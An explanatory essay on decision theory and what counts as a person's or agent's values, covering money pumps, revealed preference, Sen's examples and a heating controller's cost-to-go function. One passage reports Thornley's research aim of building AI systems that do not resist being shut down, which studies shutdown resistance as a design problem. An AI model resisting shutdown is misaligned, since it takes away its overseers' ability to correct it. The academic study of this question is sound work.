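A well-known argument holds that incomplete preferences leave people open to exploitation. Thornley traces this version to Chang and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. The graduate begins with the better-paid law contract, which scores (3.1, 1.1) on her two functions. A recruiter offers to exchange it for the music contract, which scores (1, 3). She doesn't prefer the law job, so she may accept. The recruiter then offers to exchange the music contract for the ordinary law contract, which scores (3, 1). She doesn't prefer the music job either, so she may accept again. She now has the law job she started with, but earns £500 a year less. This outcome scores lower than her starting point on both functions, and she could have foreseen both offers.

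Economists and philosophers call such a sequence a money pump. Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses money pumps to defend all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but his arguments for transitivity, continuity and independence assume completeness. If the argument against the graduate fails, the others don't apply to her.

The argument does not prove that the graduate's preferences make her lose. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can lose money by following her preferences at every step. The graduate's preferences permit each swap but don't require it. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Under this policy, once she has given up better-paid law for music, she refuses ordinary law and keeps the music contract.

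Thornley shows that the policy never forces her to act against her own preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and that she foresees the offers and her own later choices. Suppose she has turned down job A and must now choose between B and C. The policy rules out B because she likes it less than A. If she also liked C less than B, the policy would make her take the worse of the two. But then she would like both B and C less than A, and she would have known this when A was offered, so she wouldn't have turned it down.

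A defender of completeness can still object to a policy that takes past choices into account. Gustafsson argues for decision-tree separability, the principle that a rational choice depends only on the options still ahead. The graduate violates it, since whether she will exchange music for ordinary law depends on what she has already refused. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* takes Thornley's argument as a reason to doubt the principle. That seems right, at least in this case, because her history only settles a choice that her preferences leave open, and considering it saves her £500 a year.

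### An offer to complete her preferences

The recruiter can also cost her money by offering the jobs in a different order. Suppose she holds the ordinary law contract. She can exchange it for music, and then music for better-paid law. If she accepts only swaps she strictly prefers, she refuses music and never gets the raise. In the post *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell model incomplete preferences as a pair of subagents who can each veto a trade. They argue that the subagents would do better by agreeing beforehand to accept certain trades with certain probabilities, and that such agreements tend to make the whole agent's preferences complete.

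Thornley answered that only a short-sighted agent has this problem. A graduate who sees the whole sequence will exchange law for music and then either stay or move on to better-paid law. Wentworth replied that people, and any other realistic agents, rarely know which trades they will be offered. Thornley then extended his rule to cover uncertainty. If the better-paid job has an even chance of coming up, and she would take it, exchanging law for music is a lottery that scores 2.05 on both functions. Ordinary law scores 3 on one and 1 on the other, so neither option dominates.

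Jeremy Gillen objected that an agent following Thornley's rule would accept an offer to complete its preferences. He withdrew one version of the argument, which assumed that the agent would sometimes keep the ordinary job when it could get a better one. Another of his examples, about an AI system that can cause its own shutdown, doesn't need that assumption, and the same arithmetic applies to the graduate.

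Suppose there is a 90% chance that the law firm will offer her the higher salary and a 10% chance that it will offer the ordinary one, and she is about to learn which. If she plans to toss a coin between law and music in either case, she has a 45% chance of better-paid law, a 5% chance of ordinary law and a 50% chance of music. She could instead commit to choosing music if the salary is ordinary, and to choosing it with a probability of about 44% if the salary is high. She would still have a 50% chance of music, but her chance of better-paid law would rise to 50% and she would have no chance of ordinary law. This plan scores higher on both functions, so she should commit to it.

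Once she has done so, she will reliably choose music over ordinary law, although she has no preference between them. An observer could describe her as maximising a single utility function that weights the first function by 0.475 and the second by 0.525. Better-paid law and music both score 2.05 on it, and ordinary law scores 1.95. More generally, if there are finitely many functions and she can randomise between finitely many plans, any plan that no other plan beats on every function maximises some weighted average of the functions.

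Thornley maintains that her preferences are still incomplete. When nobody has set up a chain of trades, she can go back and forth between law and music, and keep doing so after the raise, which no agent with a complete ranking would do. But in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?* he concedes part of Gillen's point. Filling a gap in her preferences wouldn't lead her to do anything she now ranks below an alternative, so she has no evident reason to refuse an offer to fill it. He calls this a serious limitation for his own project, which aims to use gaps of this kind to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

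Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a more general rule for planning with incomplete preferences and proves that an agent following it never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even under uncertainty. To examine whether such agents end up behaving as if their preferences were complete, Petersen imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict that it will stop there. This doesn't show that it preferred the hay, because it could just as well have set off towards the water.

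Thornley and Petersen have shown that an agent can have incomplete preferences without being exploitable. Gillen has shown that a careful agent's plan may be indistinguishable from utility maximisation while it lasts. The function that fits the graduate's plan is only a fitted utility function. She could have committed to a different plan that was no worse by her own standards, and an observer would then have attributed different weights to her. If her values are whichever function fits her plan, she acquired them by choosing arbitrarily between plans.

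The money pump also doesn't determine how she should complete her preferences. If she were convinced that she ought to have complete preferences, she could give law 60% of the weight or 40%, and either would protect her equally well from the recruiter. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that many decision theorists don't require completeness, only that a person's preferences could be extended to a complete ranking without contradiction. The graduate's preferences meet this requirement, since they could be extended in many ways.

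### Why she prefers what she prefers

Suppose that she does rank every career, and that one utility function represents her preferences perfectly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that the function would still leave out much of what people mean by values. Preference is a "thin" concept, meaning only that one option is better than another in some sense. Helpfulness, honesty, beauty, humour and health are "thick" concepts, because they both describe and evaluate. A man who calls his lawyer honest praises her and also tells you something about how she deals with clients.

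Two graduates might both give law a score of 3 and music a score of 1, one because she wants to defend tenants against eviction and the other because she likes winning arguments. These reasons matter when the graduates face a new option. If a debating school offers them both jobs, we can't tell from their scores for law and music which of them will be interested.

Honesty, helpfulness and the other values could be inputs to a utility function that scores a career on each value and adds up the scores with suitable weights. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that adding them up assumes all values are commensurable. Its counterexample is someone who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to one that offers material security without political freedom.

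The other answer is that evaluative concepts aren't features anyone can observe directly in an option. To judge whether an action is helpful, an observer has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to it. Judging a research paper's novelty requires comparing it with what the field already knows. The paper therefore proposes to model a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options under each concept separately, then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, and then chooses, possibly with some comparisons unresolved.

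Difficult trade-offs are a problem for the utility account only if they leave a person's ranking incomplete. Complex concepts make a utility function hard to write down or learn, but one can still exist, because a function can depend on the result of a very complicated judgement. The three-stage model adds an account of where the final ranking comes from, which a defender of the utility account can treat as a theory of how people arrive at their values. Whether it also describes part of the values themselves depends on whether a person's values include their reasons.

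### Miriam's vaccination

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, makes the case for reasons with a simpler example. Miriam values being vaccinated against the flu, and she values not having the flu. A utility function can give each of these a number. It can't record that she values the vaccination because she values staying free of flu.

To represent that connection, de Font-Reaulx proposes a formula. The total value of an outcome o to a person is its intrinsic value r(o), plus the difference it makes to other outcomes she cares about:

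V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

For each other outcome x, the impact is the expected value of x happening or not happening if o occurs, minus the same expected value if o doesn't occur. Suppose Miriam gives the flu a value of −50 and its absence a value of 0, and believes that the vaccine lowers her risk from 30% to 10%. If she sees nothing good in the injection itself, being vaccinated has a value of:

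(0.10 × −50) − (0.30 × −50) = 10

Her neighbour Nora is already immune but regards vaccination as a civic duty, so she also values it at 10, but intrinsically. If they hear that this year's vaccine doesn't work, its value falls to 0 for Miriam and stays at 10 for Nora. Anyone who had recorded only the number 10 for each woman would expect them to respond the same way, and would be wrong about one of them.

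The structure also lets us predict values a person has never shown. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would value not having a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers this from more basic things the cousin presumably wants, such as good health, and from what everyone believes about scorpions.

A defender of the utility account can accept all of this and answer that the reasons belong in Miriam's beliefs, since expected utility theory uses beliefs as well as utilities. If Miriam's utility function scores only flu and no flu, the theory combines it with her beliefs about the vaccine and predicts that she'll get the injection, and that she'll stop once she learns it doesn't work. Nora's utility function also scores doing her duty. The formula supports this reply because it computes V from intrinsic values and probabilities. The criticism therefore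 applies to someone who equates a person's values with a single list of scores for everything she wants, and much less to someone who uses "values" only for her utilities over fully described outcomes.

If a reason isn't a belief about consequences, the defender can write it into the outcome. "Winning the case honestly" and "winning the case by deceiving the judge" then count as different outcomes, and a lawyer who cares about honesty will give the first a higher utility. This is fair if she would distinguish them herself. But the function still only lists which outcomes score higher, and we need the concept of honesty to explain what those outcomes have in common. The reply also has the same drawback as redefining the outcomes in Allais's problem, because it makes a utility function easier to fit to any choices.

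## A guest who leaves the last apple

Someone who watched Miriam and Nora queue for their injections couldn't tell that they had come for different reasons. Many economists don't mind this. In 1938 Paul Samuelson began what economists now call revealed preference theory, to rid economics of utility and other mental quantities that nobody could observe. Economists widely believed that utility couldn't be measured, so he concluded that a theory of demand built on it had shaky foundations. He wanted to derive the theory from assumptions about what people buy.

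The strongest form of revealed preference theory is the behaviourism about preference that Dietrich and List reject. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, describes it as the view that there is no gap between what an agent chooses and what he prefers. This definition of preference would suit the utility account of values, because anything that chose consistently would then have a utility function.

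### From purchases to a utility function

Samuelson's main condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she never buys B when she could afford A. Let p·A be the cost of basket A at prices p, and suppose she always spends her whole budget. If she buys A at prices p and B at prices q, the axiom requires:

if p·B ≤ p·A, then q·A > q·B

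This doesn't rule out every inconsistency. Suppose she has £5 a week. Basket A is two bags of apples and a loaf of bread, basket B is two loaves and a piece of cheese, and basket C is a bag of apples and two pieces of cheese.

| Week | Apples | Bread | Cheese | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2 | £1 | £2 | £5 | £4 | £6 | A |
| 2 | £2 | £2 | £1 | £6 | £5 | £4 | B |
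| 3 | £1 | £2 | £2 | £4 | £6 | £5 | C |

She never violates the weak axiom. In week 1 she buys A when she could afford B, but in week 2 she buys B when A costs £6, which she can't afford. The same is true of B and C, and of C and A. Yet her purchases run in a circle, so no utility function fits them. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker replaced the weak axiom with a stronger one that forbids circles of any length, and proved that it has the same consequences for demand as ordinal utility theory, in which utilities only rank the options. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases.

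Houthakker's result means that no record of purchases could support one theory over the other. It leaves open whether the shopper has psychological preferences, because someone who compares how much she would enjoy each basket will avoid circles, but so might someone who doesn't. Samuelson had wanted to abolish utility, but the proof allowed economists to keep it as shorthand for consistent purchases.

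### One apple or two

A guest at a dinner party sees one apple left in the bowl and takes nothing. If there had been a second apple next to it, he would have taken the first. Let x be taking nothing, y taking the first apple and z taking the second. If C(S) is what he chooses from a menu S, then:

C({x, y}) = {x}

C({x, y, z}) = {y}

The example is Amartya Sen's. As *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, a person violates the weak axiom if he chooses one thing when another is available and later chooses the second when the first is available. The guest does this with an apple and nothing at all. He also violates a condition that economists call α (alpha): whatever someone chooses from a large menu, he must also choose from any smaller menu that still includes it. In the same way, the tallest person in a country is also the tallest in her own town. No utility function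 over x, y and z fits the guest's choices, since the first requires u(x) > u(y) and the second requires u(y) ≥ u(x).

But the guest isn't confused. He wants an apple, and he doesn't want to be the person who takes the last one. Another guest might make the same two choices because he keeps forgetting whether he likes apples. An observer who records only x, y and z can't tell the two guests apart. The test also passes people it should arguably fail, since someone who always picked the fruit he liked least would satisfy α.

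Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Unlike statements, acts of choosing can contradict each other only once someone has interpreted what the person was trying to do. In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (Sen 2012), he answers yes.

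Menus can also change what people believe. In an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 book on decision theory, a diner orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. He doesn't want the frog's legs, but he sees them as a sign that the kitchen can cook a steak properly. Sen calls this the epistemic value of the menu. The guest, by contrast, learns nothing about the apple from seeing a second one, but the second one makes it acceptable to take the first.

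### Redescribing the apple

Economists usually reconcile the guest's choices with utility maximisation by describing his options in more detail. "Taking an apple and leaving one for others" becomes a different outcome from "taking the last apple". If the first scores 2, taking nothing scores 1 and taking the last apple scores 0, he maximises utility on both occasions. The same method worked for the person who chose A and D in Allais's problem, where "nothing" became "nothing, after turning down a certain million".

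If outcomes could be redescribed without limit, however, no choice would be inconsistent. An observer could include the whole menu in each outcome, so that "an apple chosen from a bowl of two" and "an apple chosen from a bowl of three" were different outcomes, and no outcome appeared on two menus. Scoring every chosen outcome 1 and every rejected outcome 0 would then fit the polite guest, the forgetful guest and a falling stone equally well. These scores would not help the observer predict what either guest would do with a bowl of four.

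John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. It can be rational to mind taking the last apple, so taking it is a different outcome from taking one of several. But if a guest takes or leaves an apple depending on whether it lies to the left or right of a pear, and has no further reason, the apple's position doesn't make the outcome different, so his choices are inconsistent.

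In Broome's own example, a man called Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering in the Alps, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go climbing. These preferences are circular unless "home, having refused the mountains" differs from "home, having refused Rome". Under Broome's rule, Maurice may draw this distinction only if it is rational to care about having refused the mountains, and we can't learn whether it is from his choices.

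So the rule makes consistency a real requirement again by relying on a judgement about what is worth caring about. This doesn't trouble Broome, who wasn't trying to eliminate such judgements, but it defeats Samuelson's purpose. It is also a problem for an account of values meant to cover every kind of agent, because a creature very different from us might care about left and right. A more permissive rule would distinguish outcomes wherever the agent actually cares about the difference. That would respect unusual tastes, but it would require information that revealed preference theory was supposed to do without.

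A behaviourist can answer that redescriptions are hypotheses that further choices can test. If the guest dislikes taking the last apple, he should also leave the last pear, and he might take the apple once the host mentions another bag in the kitchen. An observer who fixes the description in advance can be wrong about both predictions. This is a good answer to the charge that redescription always makes the theory empty. But an observer who knew nothing about manners would have no more reason to try "the last apple" than "the apple nearest the window", so the method still depends on some idea of what people care about.

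### Romeo in the tomb

The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses *Romeo and Juliet* to argue that choices reveal preferences only together with beliefs. Romeo finds Juliet in her family's tomb and poisons himself because he believes she is dead. She is only drugged, and he could leave with her if he waited. Someone who considered only the options Romeo really had would conclude that he preferred death to a life with Juliet, when in fact he preferred the reverse.

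Suppose life with Juliet has a utility of 1 for him, death 0 and life without her −1. If q is his probability that she is alive, the expected utility of waiting is:

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

Romeo takes the poison if q is below one half, and in the play q is close to 0. But a Romeo who was certain that Juliet was alive, and who gave life with her a utility of −1, would also have taken it. We therefore can't infer his beliefs or his preferences from this choice alone, though if we knew one, we could infer something about the other.

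More choices would help, because Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory derives an agent's probabilities as well as his utilities from a sufficiently rich set of preferences. A friend could offer Romeo a choice between a horse if Juliet wakes and the same horse if a coin lands heads. If he prefers the coin, he seems to think she has less than an even chance of waking. But this inference assumes that a horse is worth as much to him without Juliet as with her, and he may have no use for one if she is dead. Robert Aumann raised this problem in a letter to Savage, using the example of a man whose beloved wife is about to have a dangerous operation.

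Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts that beliefs matter but gives them a limited role. An economist should describe an agent's options as the agent believes them to be, including any feature she perceives whose presence or absence would change her choice. Under such a description, Romeo chose between death and a life without Juliet, and his choice shows that he preferred death. His preference is still a choice, and his mental states enter only into the description of his options.

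This handles Romeo's case, but it means an observer can no longer tell what someone has chosen just by watching, because two men who drink the same poison in the same tomb may have chosen between different things. The observer also needs to know what each man believes, and observers usually work that out by making assumptions about what people want. Thoma's rule does leave room for inconsistency, because someone can still choose differently in two situations without noticing any relevant difference between them.

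The philosopher Lukas Beck objects that the rule only renames preferences. The guest's choice depends on whether an apple is the last one, but not on its position in the bowl, because he cares only about the former. An economist who lists the features that change the guest's choices therefore lists what matters to him. Thoma can reply that the economist finds these features by varying them and watching what the guest chooses, without asking why they matter. Both descriptions are correct, and Beck and Thoma seem to disagree about little except whether to call the result psychology.

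### Two boys and two apples

Choices also may not show what someone's values are for. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) criticizes the assumption, quoted from the Victorian economist Francis Edgeworth, that every agent acts only from self-interest. He distinguishes two ways other people can matter to someone. Sympathy is concern for others that affects a person's own welfare, as when another person's pain makes him miserable. A person acts from commitment when he chooses something that he expects to leave him worse off than an available alternative.

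Three guests might all leave the last apple. One would feel wretched watching a latecomer go without. Another would enjoy the apple and forget the latecomer, but thinks taking it would be wrong. The third suspects that the others avoided it because it's rotten. The redescribed utility function gives "taking the last apple" the lowest score for all three, even though only the second guest acts from commitment and the third acts from self-interest.

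Sen also tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains, the second asks which one he would have taken. "The small one," says the first. "Then you have nothing to complain about," the second replies, "because that's the one you got." Sen points out that the reply would be fair if the first boy had been acting from sympathy, since he would have lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have taken the small apple because he thought he ought to, even though he wanted the large one.

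*Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) highlights Sen's conclusion that commitment separates what people choose from what serves their own welfare. Sympathy doesn't do this, and Sen considers actions based on it egoistic in an important sense. In *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, Peacock (2019) finds two kinds of sympathy in Sen's essay: a contemplative kind, which is a feeling, and an active kind, which motivates people to act. An action is easier to call egoistic if its purpose is to relieve the agent's own distress than if its purpose is to help someone else.

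The wedge between choice and welfare refutes anyone who infers a person's welfare from her choices, as economists often do when they evaluate policies. It doesn't refute the utility account of values, which doesn't equate a person's utility with her good. Hausman defends economists' concept of preference in a similar way. He takes a person's preferences to rank options by everything she considers relevant, including her moral commitments, so she can prefer an outcome without thinking it benefits her.

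The boys' story is harder for a definition that uses only choices. The first boy cares how the second behaves, but he never gets to choose between a greedy companion and a considerate one. Hausman notes that game theory has to assign each player utilities for outcomes that only another player can bring about. Voters likewise have preferences about who wins an election, though no single voter chooses the winner. A behaviourist can appeal to what the boy would choose if he could control his companion, but that is a prediction about the boy rather than something he does, and something about him now has to make it true.

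Sen wanted a richer structure than one ranking, so he proposed that people also rank their possible rankings. For example, someone who enjoys meat may wish he liked vegetarian food more. One could try to fit this into a larger utility function that also scores the person's tastes, but that function would have to include a preference that his meals, taken on their own, seem to contradict.

### The case for ignoring the mind

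Okasha (2015) observes in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that philosophers typically treat utilities as psychologically real, while economists treat them as mere representations of preferences. The economists have serious reasons for this. In a 2008 essay defending what they call mindless economics, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that economic models contain no claims about the brain, so brain scans can't refute them. Ken Binmore, another defender of revealed preference, holds that an apple has more utility because someone chooses it, and warns against saying that he chooses it because it has more utility.

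Thoma (2021) makes the best case for this view in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. People act from habit, impulse, obligation and careful calculation, and psychologists disagree about how these work. A theory of consistent choice can cover all these kinds of action. It has also been useful in studying rats, pigeons and non-human primates, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. If a preference had to be a considered judgement, the theory would not apply to most of these cases.

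Her main argument is about how finely decision theory has to describe outcomes. One morning she drinks coffee because she prefers the taste. The next morning she drinks tea because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. A consistent ranking of her drinks must distinguish coffee on a quiet day from coffee before a meeting, and eventually also mention whether the milk is running out. She doubts that people have mental attitudes towards anything so specific. On the quiet day she just wanted coffee. We ordinarily explain her choices by a few general desires, such as a taste for coffee and a wish to stay calm. Decision theory helps us find these desires by displaying the pattern in her choices, and it doesn't need to add a mental state for each detailed outcome.

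This argument applies well to the guest. He probably has no standing attitude towards "an apple from a bowl of two, with the host watching". He likes apples and he has manners. But the argument also weakens the utility account. If Thoma is right, we would ordinarily call his liking for apples and his manners his values, and the utility function over detailed outcomes is only evidence of them.

Mentalists object that preferences can't explain choices if they only restate them. The economist Ian Little answered in 1949, in a comparison Thoma quotes, that a map of England explains the terrain even though the mapmaker drew it only from the terrain. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, develops this idea into a theory of explanation. On her account, revealed preferences can explain a choice without causing it, by showing how it fits with many others.

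A utility function that only summarizes someone's choices is useful for predicting what they will choose next. But Beck points out that economists also make causal claims about preferences. Suppose the host physically forces the guest to take the last apple. Nobody expects the guest to take the last pear tomorrow as a result. If the host instead persuades him that leaving food is an insult to the cook, he will probably take both, because persuasion changes whatever lies behind his choices.

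Beck prefers functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, and Dietrich and List also defend a version of it. On this view, a preference is whatever inside the guest combines with his beliefs to produce his choices. It needn't be conscious, and it can be a complicated mechanism that responds to meetings, milk and manners. This answers Thoma's point about detail, because one mechanism can produce many detailed preferences without storing each one. Functionalism also makes it informative to explain choices by preferences. Someone who saw Thoma only on quiet mornings could summarise her choices by ranking coffee above tea, but that ranking would be false as a claim about what produces her choices, because the same mechanism leads her to choose tea before a meeting.

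### What a behavioural definition can keep

The apple and poison examples refute a definition of preference that uses only observed choices between options as an onlooker would describe them, but they don't refute every behavioural definition. One could instead define a preference as a disposition to choose one option over another as the agent understands them, and require the observer to fix the descriptions before testing them on new choices. This definition gives the right preferences for Romeo and the guest. It is also close to functionalism, since a disposition has to depend on something inside the agent, though the definition doesn't specify what.

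Such a definition can distinguish between some of the guests who leave the last apple. Suppose the host offers a drink that would make a guest forget the latecomer as soon as he had eaten. The guest who only wants to avoid feeling wretched has a reason to take both the drink and the apple, while the committed guest still leaves the apple. A guest moved by Peacock's active kind of sympathy would leave it too, so distinguishing him from the committed guest would take another test. Behaviour can reveal more about motives than Sen's two bowls suggest, but only if the observer already has some idea of which motives to look for.

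The definition isn't limited to humans either. Hausman treats human preferences as mental states, but he accepts that committees, other animals and robots can have dispositions to choose that depend on their beliefs. The utility account can therefore cover them too, but working out what a committee or a robot prefers requires first knowing what it believes its options are, as well as observing its behaviour.

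## A heating controller and its cost-to-go function

People say a heating controller wants the room to be at 20°C. Its designer knows exactly what it minimises and how, but nobody knows this about the guest who left the apple. So we can check which quantity in the controller's decision problem, if any, deserves to be called its values.

Let x be the temperature error, meaning the number of degrees by which the room is too warm. At 16°C the error is −4. Every hour the controller chooses an amount of heating u, with a negative u for cooling, and the error becomes x + u. Each hour has a stage cost of:

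x² + 2u²

The first term penalises discomfort and the second penalises energy use. The controller should minimise their total over all future hours. If the room is at 16°C, doing nothing adds 16 to the total every hour forever. Heating it by four degrees at once adds 48 (16 for discomfort and 32 for energy) and nothing afterwards. Spreading the heating over several hours gives a lower total, but there are infinitely many ways to spread it.

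### The Bellman equation

In the 1950s Richard Bellman developed a method, dynamic programming, that makes it unnecessary to compare whole schedules. Let J(x) be the lowest possible cost-to-go from error x. The Bellman equation for the controller is:

J(x) = min over u of [x² + 2u² + J(x + u)]

In words, the cost-to-go of a state is the cost of the next step plus the cost-to-go of the state that step leads to, when the agent chooses the action that minimizes this sum. If the next state depends on chance, the expected cost-to-go replaces J(x + u).

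J appears on both sides, so one way to solve the equation is to guess its form. Suppose J(x) = Px² for some number P. The controller then has to minimise x² + 2u² + P(x + u)². This expression is smallest where its slope with respect to u is zero:

4u + 2P(x + u) = 0, and therefore u = −Px/(2 + P)

Putting this action back into the equation gives P = 1 + 2P/(2 + P), or P² − P − 2 = 0. The positive solution is P = 2. So the cost-to-go is 2x² and the best action is u = −x/2, which removes half of the remaining error every hour.

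Starting from 16°C, the controller heats the room by two degrees, then one, then half a degree, and so on. The hourly costs are 24, 6, 1.5 and so on, which add up to 32, or 2 × (−4)².

### A weaker heater

Now suppose the landlord installs a weaker heater, so the same amount of heating changes the temperature by half as much. The next hour's error becomes x + u/2, while the stage cost is still x² + 2u². The same steps give P² − P − 8 = 0, so P is about 3.37 and the best action is about −0.59x. The controller heats more, but the error shrinks by only 30% an hour. Starting from 16°C, the total cost is about 54 instead of 32.

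The new heater changed how long the cold lasts and how much energy it takes to get rid of it, but the stage cost penalises a degree of error exactly as much as before. If the controller's values were its cost-to-go function, the new heater would have made it dislike a cold room almost 70% more. A cost-to-go function combines what the stage cost penalises with how the world works, so it is a poor candidate for what an agent ultimately values.

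The utility account avoids this mistake because an outcome here is a complete history of temperatures and heating. Two identical histories have the same total stage cost, and so the same utility, whichever heater produced them. The problem is more serious for Sotala's definition of human values, because an estimate of future reward is a kind of cost-to-go with the sign reversed. He could answer that people do say they value things as means, as Miriam values her vaccination, but she minds the flu just as much when the vaccine doesn't work.

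### Two goals at once

When two stage costs are added, their cost-to-go functions generally don't add. Suppose the government adds a tax of 4u² to the controller's stage cost, with the original heater. The new stage cost is x² + 6u², the cost-to-go is 3x² and the best action is −x/3. Taken separately, the original goal has a cost-to-go of 2x², and the tax has a cost-to-go of zero because the controller can avoid it by never heating. These add up to 2x² rather than 3x².

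The two separate cost-to-go functions add up to less than the true combined cost because each is calculated as if the controller did what is best for one goal alone, and it can't both heat and not heat in the same hour. If we fix a single rule in advance, the costs for the two goals do sum to the total. Under the rule −x/3, the original goal costs 2.2x² and the tax costs 0.8x², for a total of 3x². Averaging the two separately optimal actions gives −x/4, which costs more, about 3.14x².

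Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, make the same point with a rat. In one situation, its goal is to reach a big cheese and collect a small blue one on the way. In another, its goal is to reach the big cheese and collect a small pink one. Averaging the best paths for the two goals might send the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. A rat that combined the goals before planning its path would collect all three.

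So goals have to be combined before planning, and stage costs are convenient for this because one can add them. But they can't express every preference. Suppose a landlady wants the heating at the same setting day and night, but doesn't mind whether it is low or high. An hourly reward that depends only on the time of day and the current setting can't represent this. Ranking "low, low" above "low, high" requires a higher reward for low than for high at night, while ranking "high, high" above "high, low" requires the opposite.

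A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Abel and Ho describe a general theorem, which Abel proved with other colleagues in 2021, that every finite decision process of this kind has some set of acceptable policies that no such reward function can separate from the rest. Such a reward function can express the landlady's preference if the description of the night includes the daytime setting. A utility function over whole histories can express it without that addition.

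They also report a 2023 finding by Bowling and colleagues that step-by-step rewards can represent a preference between policies if and only if the preference satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a further axiom about time. If the future counts as much as the present, this axiom implies that when a coin decides between two futures, the agent doesn't mind which of the two starts with an extra hour of cold. An agent could therefore have a utility function but no stage cost.

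### Which costs make a controller optimal?

An engineer who finds the controller in an old house might see only that it follows the rule u = −x/2. To learn what it minimises, she would have to run the calculation backwards. Kalaba and Bellman (1963) studied a problem of this kind in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, starting from an optimal policy and looking for the criteria that lead to it. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) credits the engineer Rudolf Kalman with proposing inverse optimal control in 1964. He asked which costs, if any, make a given controller optimal. Later researchers applied the same idea to learning agents and called it inverse reinforcement learning.

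*Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) divides the task into two steps. The engineer first determines whether any quadratic cost could have produced the controller and, if so, whether that cost is unique. She then reconstructs the best candidate, or an approximation if none fits exactly.

Both steps are short for the heating controller. With the original heater, suppose the rule is u = −kx and the stage cost has the form qx² + ru², where q and r are positive. The Bellman equation makes the rule optimal exactly when:

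r/q = (1 − k)/k²

For k = 1/2 the ratio is 2, so x² + 2u² fits. But 5x² + 10u² fits equally well, with a cost-to-go of 10x². The textbook chapter *Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control* notes that multiplying the whole cost by any positive constant leaves the problem unchanged. This only changes the unit, as with the gambler's utilities, so the two costs are equivalent.

The formula also rules some controllers out, so the claim that a controller minimises a cost of this form can be false. If k is 1.5, the ratio is negative, so no positive q and r fit. When a room is four degrees too cold, such a controller heats it by six degrees, which leaves it two degrees too warm. The rule −x/2 would use a third of the heating and leave the room two degrees too cold, which has the same cost as two degrees too warm.

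But this test works only because the engineer has restricted the form of the cost in advance. A stage cost of (u + x/2)² penalises only departures from the rule −x/2, not cold or energy use, and it makes that rule optimal too. A stage cost that is always zero makes every rule optimal. No observation made with the original heater can distinguish these costs from x² + 2u², although they rank temperature histories very differently. Observations made with the weaker heater do distinguish some of them.

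| Stage cost | Best action with the original heater | Best action with the weaker heater |
|---|---|---|
| x² + 2u² | −0.50x | −0.59x |
| 5x² + 10u² | −0.50x | −0.59x |
| (u + x/2)² | −0.50x | −0.50x |
| 0 | anything | anything |

Suppose there are two controllers. The fixed controller has the rule −x/2 wired into it. The planning controller stores the cost x² + 2u², measures its heater's strength and solves the Bellman equation again whenever that strength changes. With the original heater, they behave identically. With a replacement heater of a different strength, the planning controller switches to −0.59x, while the fixed controller keeps using −x/2. The function x² + 2u² predicts the planning controller's behavior with both heaters. For the fixed controller, it is only a fitted utility function, and it stops fitting when the heater changes.

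The engineer also has to be right about the heater's strength. If she finds the rule −x/2 and wrongly assumes the heater is the weaker one, the same calculation gives her x² + 3u², and she overestimates how much the controller penalises energy use. Romeo's observers had the same problem when they didn't know his beliefs.

### Purpose as feedback

Does either controller value warmth? *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) made an influential argument that such machines have purposes. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's failed attempt to build a wartime device that could predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

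Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a goal. A goal, for them, is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. They argue that some machines have no purpose in this sense. A clock serves its owner's purposes, but its movement has no final condition. A gun has no purpose of its own either, since people can fire it at random as well as aim it. A torpedo that homes in on a ship does have a purpose, because signals from the ship keep correcting its course. They suggest that all purposeful behaviour requires this kind of negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls what the object does next.

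Both heating controllers qualify, since each heats in proportion to the error. Machines that overcorrect qualify too. For example, a controller with the rule u = −2.5x would take a room from four degrees too cold to six degrees too warm, then to nine degrees too cold, and so on. Rosenblueth and colleagues discuss machines that swing back and forth like this, and compare them to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. Such a patient can sit still easily, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

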